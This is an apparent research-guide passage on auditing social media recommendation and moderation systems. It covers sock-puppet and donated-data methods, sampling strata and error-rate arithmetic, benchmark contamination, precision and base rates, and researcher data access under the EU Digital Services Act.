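Users' earlier exposure to a feed algorithm affects an audit's findings. Researchers who worked with Meta during the 2020 US election replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues would have reported the same for X if they had tested only switching the algorithm off.

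| Method | Whose experience it samples | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted sock puppets | Invented users with chosen histories | How real people choose, and how many resemble the puppets |
| Counterfactual bots | Real people whose browsing was on record | What those people would have watched without recommendations |
| Donated data | Volunteers | People who do not volunteer, and what donors would have seen with another history |
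| Independent experiments | Participants who agree to change a setting | Changes that users cannot make themselves |
| Experiments with the platform | Users whom the platform includes | Questions that the platform does not agree to test |

### Do scripted accounts overstate the effect?

Critics of sock puppets say the accounts have unrealistic histories and follow recommendations too readily. Hosseinmardi and colleagues object that some audits assume viewing far more extreme than any real user's. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their accounts always took the next recommendation and that they had no data on what real users click. Chandio and colleagues describe a simulation by Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West in which users who always took the next recommendation saw more and more niche content, but the system made niche content less prominent for users who chose according to their own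 tastes.

The finding that 36.1% of accounts encountered a problematic channel probably depends more on how persistently the accounts followed recommendations than on their political mix. The figure was 40% for very-right accounts and 32% for centrist ones, so giving the very-right accounts less weight would hardly change the overall result. But all of the accounts followed recommendations for 20 steps, and perhaps few people do that.

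Haroon and colleagues reply that they are less concerned with the average user than with people who are already susceptible, among whom the worst effects would arise. Such people are hard to study in other ways. Only 1.12% of the viewing histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues sampled fell into their far-right group, and at that rate a donation project with 347 people would include about four such people.

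This is a good reason to build accounts that represent rare users, but it does not settle how those accounts should behave. Hosseinmardi and colleagues deliberately sampled the same kind of viewer and found that the moderating effect was strongest for them. The two teams agree that rare users matter, and they partly agree on the result. Ribeiro, who worked on the counterfactual bots, told Tech Policy Press that the findings of Haroon and colleagues indicate that following the recommendations leads to more extreme ones.

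Scripted accounts can also understate what a system does. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, lists as limitations that its accounts were new, that each had a single interest, and that the main data collection lasted ten days. Platforms adjust recommendations over time, so an older account might receive a more closely tailored feed.

Auditors can check that an account has the profile they intended. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts on left-leaning or right-leaning channels, then examined whether TikTok's recommendations to them reflected that leaning. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a way to clone accounts after one initial run, so that researchers can try different feed controls on accounts with the same history. Both methods make comparisons cleaner, but neither shows that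 the chosen history is typical.

Donated data could show how often people accept a recommendation, but an auditor can't just multiply a sock-puppet result by that rate, because each skipped video changes later recommendations. The auditor would have to run new accounts that skip videos as real people do.

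## Choosing test data without the developer's help

An outside auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot use the model's activations, its training data or a sample of its live traffic to choose test data. Each of these gaps rules out some findings, however well the auditor chooses the inputs.

| What the auditor lacks | Findings this rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
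| Activations | Probes, circuits, feature labels, and claims about which component causes an error | Showing which changes to an input change the output |
| Training data | Why the system learned to react to a word, and whether it has already seen a test item | Comparing results on published and unpublished items |
| Live traffic | How often errors occur in use, and what share of removals are wrong | Measuring error rates for chosen kinds of input |

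### How much query access can show

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them query a system. Cen and Alur sum up the argument in five points in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*. With this access alone, auditors struggle to build a general picture of the system from separate queries. They can't study its components one at a time, and the explanation methods available to them have limitations. Tests that are too simple can mislead them. When a system breaks a rule, they can't suggest how to fix it.

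Cen and Alur put more weight on the advantages of query access. An auditor can reuse a test after the developer changes the model, try situations that have not yet come up in practice, and repeat the test cheaply. They accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice, and that auditors often need other information. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls query access the minimum for an informative audit. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since the minimum may not be enough.

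Both replies also go too far in stating that the results of a query audit are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. This is guaranteed only for the inputs that the auditor sent, and only if the auditor queries the same system that the public uses. The differences between chatbots' APIs and websites give some reason to doubt that the systems are the same.

Better test data can address some of the objections, because a well-chosen set of inputs gives a broader picture of a system and is less likely to mislead. But it can't separate the system's components, and it gives only indirect hints about how to fix any problems.

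### The claim and the population

An auditor should begin by writing down the claim that the audit will test. The claim should be specific enough that the audit could disprove it, such as "the service removes more than 5% of the posts that the rules allow." A claim like "the service over-moderates" is too vague, because almost any result could support it.

Cen and Alur propose treating such claims as statistical hypotheses. The null hypothesis works like a legal presumption, which stands until someone produces enough evidence against it. Suppose an auditor tests 400 randomly chosen allowed posts against a 5% limit on wrongful removals. A service exactly at the limit would wrongly remove 20 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. At the usual 5% significance level, 28 or more wrongful removals would be evidence that the service exceeds the limit, and 12 or fewer would be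 evidence that it stays below. With 13 to 27, the service passes if the auditor has to prove a breach and fails if the company has to prove compliance. The auditor should therefore settle who has the burden of proof before seeing any results.

The claim must also specify a population, meaning all the inputs it covers. "5% of allowed posts" could refer to every post on a platform in one month, to posts in Welsh, or to posts by people who write about their own religion. A service may meet the limit for one of these populations but not for another.

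The error rate also depends on whether it is calculated over posts, views or users. If a service wrongly removes 2% of allowed posts at random, a user who writes 100 allowed posts a month has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, of losing at least one. A company could therefore truthfully report that it gets 98% of allowed posts right even though most of its active users have had a post wrongly removed.

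### Strata and their weights

An auditor can divide the population into groups, called strata, before choosing test inputs. This is useful when the error rate probably differs between groups, for example by language, topic, length or the presence of an identity term. Too many strata make labelling expensive. Five languages, four topics, three lengths and two kinds of wording make 120 combinations, and 300 posts for each would require 36,000 labelled posts. Most auditors will have to choose the few divisions that matter most for their claim.

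Suppose an auditor tests 300 allowed posts from each of three strata, with these results:

| Kind of allowed post | Wrongly removed | Rate | Share of allowed posts on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes or reclaims a slur | 120 of 300 | 40% | 1% |
| Contains an identity term but no slur | 60 of 300 | 20% | 4% |
| Neither | 6 of 300 | 2% | 95% |

The service wrongly removed 186 of the 900 posts, or 20.7%. To estimate the rate for the platform, the auditor has to weight each stratum by its share of the allowed posts there:

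overall rate = Σ (share of stratum × rate in stratum)

= 0.01 × 40% + 0.04 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.1%

The unweighted 20.7% describes only the auditor's collection. The 3.1% figure alone is also a poor summary, because the two smaller strata make up 5% of allowed posts but account for 39% of the wrongful removals.

The number of posts to take from each stratum depends on the claim. If the auditor could instead draw 900 allowed posts at random from the platform, the sample would contain about nine that quote a slur. The table compares the standard deviations of the estimates, in percentage points.

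| Design | Rate for posts that quote a slur | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 posts from each stratum | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 900 posts at random | 16 | 0.6 |

Random sampling estimates the overall rate slightly better than drawing the same number of examples from each group, but it provides almost no information about the smallest group. Equal samples work better for an auditor who wants to compare groups.

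Without live traffic, the auditor has to find the shares elsewhere or assume them. Harpenau and colleagues mention that auditors of advertising systems reuse the statistics platforms give to advertisers, such as how views are distributed. Similar figures might provide rough shares by country or age group, though not by the wording of posts.

Test data collected from public posts leaves out whatever the system has already removed. Suppose users write a million posts, 1% of which break the rules, and the system removes 90% of those and 5% of the allowed ones. Of the 941,500 posts still visible, 1,000 break the rules. An auditor who counted only visible posts would estimate that about 0.1% of posts break the rules, a tenth of the true share.

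### Public, new and user-supplied material

After choosing the strata, the auditor needs test examples for each one. Public benchmarks are already labeled and allow comparison with earlier audits, but the vendor may have trained its system on them, in which case high scores would partly reflect memorization. The high scores of Amazon and Perspective on Civil Comments may be an example.

An auditor can look for contamination by comparing a service's accuracy on the benchmark with its accuracy on new, unpublished posts. Suppose the service classifies 95% of benchmark posts correctly but only 80% of new ones. Contamination could explain the gap, but the new posts may also be harder. The auditor can check this by running both sets through a system built before the benchmark was published. If that system scores 84% on the benchmark and 80% on the new posts, the new posts seem to be about 4 points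 harder, which leaves 11 points to explain. The remaining gap doesn't prove that the vendor trained on the benchmark, because training on similar posts from the same website could have much the same effect. Equal scores wouldn't rule out contamination either, because the new posts might be easier.

An unpublished test set also loses some of its value once the auditor uses it, because every query gives the vendor a copy of a test item. An auditor who plans to repeat the audit should hold back some items from each stratum. If the next version of the system improves on the used items but not on the ones held back, the vendor may have trained on the used items.

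Writing new posts also lets the auditor include combinations that are rare in existing data, such as harmless commands and harmful questions. But posts by one writer, or one language model, will share habits of style that the system may react to. It helps to have several writers, including members of the groups that the posts mention. Other people should then label the posts without knowing what the writers intended.

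Users can supply real posts, with the spelling, slang and context that invented ones often lack. Harpenau and colleagues describe audits in which hired users collect data through a browser extension. They warn that automated collection may violate a platform's terms of service and that the platform may block it. Surveys avoid these problems, but people may misremember what happened or give the answers they think are expected.

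Selection by the contributors can distort the results even more. People have a stronger motive to contribute a post if the platform removed it. Suppose that a platform wrongly removes 2% of allowed posts, and that users are 20 times as likely to send in a removed post as one that stayed up. The share of removed posts in the collection will be

(0.02 × 20) / (0.02 × 20 + 0.98) = 29%

Such a collection is useful for finding kinds of error the auditor had not thought of, but not for estimating how common those errors are.

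Because each source has its own faults, the auditor should use more than one source in every stratum. If all the English posts come from a benchmark and all the Welsh posts are newly written, a difference in results between the languages may only reflect the difference between the sources.

### Data from the company under audit

Companies can supply data that nobody else has, including removed posts and the reasons for their removal, but even an honest company can supply a misleading sample. Suppose a company removed 100,000 posts in a year, 5,000 of them wrongly, and restored 3,000 of those 5,000 after users complained. An auditor who asks for a random sample of removed posts may get one drawn from the 97,000 that are still down, of which only 2,000, or 2.1%, are mistakes, compared with 5% of the system's original removals.

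The problem in this example can arise in good faith when a database shows the present state of each post. But a supplier can also distort data deliberately, which can change the explanations an auditor obtains.

The auditor can reduce both risks by selecting the records instead of asking the company for a sample. The auditor asks how many removal decisions the company logged in the year, draws 500 record numbers at random and requests those records. The auditor can then see if any are missing, but still has to trust that the log is complete.

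Auditors can also check a company's data against data from other sources. Harpenau and colleagues note that researchers who use a platform's API must either trust that the data match what the platform displays or find a way to check. For example, an auditor could post 50 messages from test accounts, record what happened to each, and compare the results with the company's log.

### Fixing the set, varying it and reporting the result

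The auditor should settle the test posts, their labels and the planned calculation before sending the main queries. Otherwise the auditor can easily keep adding posts of the kind the system gets wrong, or change a doubtful label after seeing the system's decision. Suppose an auditor tries five independent test sets on a service exactly at the permitted limit and publishes only the worst result. The chance that at least one set shows a breach at the 5% significance level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

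The auditor still needs a few trial queries to check that the software works and the system accepts the posts. These should use separate posts that don't count towards the result. To prove later that the test set did not change, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, which is a short code calculated from its contents. An altered file would produce a different hash, and the hash doesn't reveal the posts to the vendor.

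After the main queries, the auditor should test how much the conclusion depends on choices that could reasonably have been different, for example by repeating the calculation without each source in turn and with stricter or looser labels. For a weighted average, the auditor should also vary each stratum's share. In the example with three strata, the estimate of 3.1% is below a limit of 5%. If posts that quote a slur made up 5% of allowed posts instead of 1%, with the share of posts containing an identity term unchanged, the estimate would rise to 4.6%, and it would reach the limit if they made up 6%. An auditor who is confident that the true share of posts quoting a slur is far below 6% doesn't need to know it exactly.

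The estimate also has sampling error, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6% to 4.6%, which is below the limit if the assumed shares are right. But if a larger share of posts quote a slur than assumed, sampling error could take the estimate over the limit.

The report should then state the claim together with its scope. In this example, it could read as follows:

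> In March, the audit sent the service 300 allowed English posts of each of three kinds through the API. The service removed 40% of those that quote or reclaim a slur, 20% of those with an identity term but no slur, and 2% of the others. If we assume these kinds make up 1%, 4% and 95% of allowed posts, the service wrongly removes about 3.1% of allowed posts overall. The audit did not cover images, other languages or posts whose meaning depends on a conversation.

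This is longer than "the service wrongly removes 3.1% of posts", and a journalist may well shorten it. The auditor can make sure the shortest version is true, for instance by putting the rates for the separate groups in the headline and giving the overall estimate in the text.

### Stress tests and representative samples

A representative sample resembles the population, usually because the auditor drew it at random. A stress test consists of inputs that the auditor chose because the system might fail on them. They support different claims:

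| Claim | Suitable test data |
|---|---|
| The service can remove a harmless post about religion | One example that others can reproduce |
| Adding an identity term raises scores | Pairs of posts that differ only in that term |
| The service wrongly removes 40% of allowed posts that quote a slur | A random sample of such posts |
| The service wrongly removes fewer than 1% of all allowed posts | A random sample of allowed posts, or strata with known shares |
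| Most of the posts that the service removes are harmless | A random sample of removals, or both error rates and the share of posts that break the rules |

The last claim depends on the base rate, meaning the share p of posts that break the rules. If the system removes a share r of those posts (its recall) and a share f of the allowed ones (its false-positive rate), the share of removals that are correct, called precision, is

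precision = r × p / [r × p + f × (1 − p)]

Suppose recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 5%. In a test set where half the posts break the rules, precision is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or 94.7%. If only 1% of posts break the rules, precision is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15.4%. Most removals are wrong whenever fewer than about 5.3% of posts break the rules. An auditor who doesn't know the base rate can report this threshold, and readers can compare it with whatever evidence they have about the base rate.

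An auditor who underestimates the base rate will also underestimate precision. In the earlier example of a million posts, the auditor who counted only visible posts would estimate the base rate at about 0.1% and precision at about 2%, when precision is actually 15.4%.

A company's own figures can have a similar problem when a total is missing. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, cite TikTok's statement that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but note that it was unclear whether this was all such content on the platform. Without the number of AI-generated videos that TikTok missed, nobody can calculate its recall.

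Sometimes an audit finds no failures at all. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing none in n independent random tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. On a platform with a million posts a day, that still allows up to 10,000 failures daily.

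The bound applies only to the population that the auditor sampled. If all 300 posts were in English, it doesn't apply to Welsh posts. It is also weak for any small group within the population. A random sample of 300 contains, on average, only three posts from a group that makes up 1% of the population, and three tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% in that group. For a stress test, the formula has no clear meaning, because the auditor did not draw the inputs at random from any population.

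Critics are right that stress tests make a system look worse than it is if someone reads the result as an overall error rate, such as by assuming that Twitch's AutoMod blocks harmless chat in general as often as it blocked the harmless statements written around sensitive phrases. A company can also object that nobody writes posts like those in the test. Posts from users help answer this objection even if they are unrepresentative, because a few real examples are enough to show that such posts exist.

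The opposite objection is that representative samples can miss serious problems. An average of 3.1% may be acceptable for a platform as a whole, but people who often quote or reclaim slurs would lose 40% of those posts. A random sample is also a poor guide to attacks, because attackers look for inputs that make the system fail.

Stress tests and paired inputs are usually more useful than a representative sample for an outside auditor with limited access, because the auditor can create the inputs and the resulting claims don't depend on unknown traffic. The auditor can still make claims about frequency if they state the shares and base rate they assumed. The developer has the traffic, so it can much more easily provide a representative sample.

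### Legal routes to the missing data

Researchers used to get much of their data from tools that companies offered voluntarily. X ended free API access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) now gives researchers some legal routes to data.

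The strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use each month. According to the legal summary *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission extended these rules in August 2026 to Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, classing ChatGPT as a search engine. A moderation service that companies buy through an API is probably not covered in its own right, so its auditors may still have to rely on queries.

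Article 37 requires these large platforms to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. They must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. Cen and Alur note that, to protect auditors' independence, the same organisation can't audit a platform for more than ten consecutive years or sell it other services in the year before or after the audit.

These auditors can ask for the live traffic that outsiders lack, though they depend on the company to supply it. They sometimes reject a company's position. In the 2026 reports, FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row, after the site again refused to introduce age verification throughout. But Scott and Jahangir caution that the published risk assessments and audits, which compare companies' performance with the systemic risks listed in the Act, don't establish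 whether companies keep users safe.

Article 40 gives researchers two routes of their own, described in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator that handles most of the large platforms. Under Article 40(12), researchers who study systemic risks in the EU apply directly to a platform for data that are already public, such as a searchable library of posts. Under Article 40(4), they can also request non-public data, but a national regulator has to vet them first. To pass, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The data must also be necessary for the research and proportionate to its purpose.

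The proportionality condition favours modest requests. An auditor who needs weights for three strata could ask for the number of posts in each, which would not require the company to disclose any private messages. Asking for removed posts is a larger request, but a random sample of a few hundred would be enough to estimate what share of removals were mistakes.

The detailed rules for non-public data are in a delegated act, a supplementary law that the European Commission adopts. It came into force on 29 October 2025. According to the Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025), platforms must comply once researchers and their projects meet the conditions.

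Progress has been slow. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and learned on 19 February 2026 that it had failed five of the seven criteria. Two of its members had taken part in an earlier pilot of the procedure, according to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026.

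None had been approved by mid-September, according to notes by Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, on a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS. Weller also described the data catalogues that platforms must publish as superficial, so researchers often have to guess what non-public data exist before they can request them. A study of several platforms needs a separate application for each.

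Access to public data has led to more enforcement. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X for breaches that included its restrictions on researchers. X has since promised eligible researchers free access and agreed to stop forbidding them to scrape public data, which would make it easier to collect real posts for a test set. The Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), published in July, gives X six months to carry out the plan. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient because its audit measures were weak, but the Commission accepted it with clarifications.

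Cases against other companies are unfinished. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) provisionally finds that both companies failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. Meta has since made binding commitments on other findings in that announcement, which concerned how users report illegal content and complain about moderation decisions. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, dated 30 November 2026, doesn't mention access for researchers.

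Outside evidence can influence enforcement even when researchers have no special access. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not done enough against scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It based this finding partly on publicly available evidence from outside the company, along with Meta's own replies and complaints from national regulators (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).
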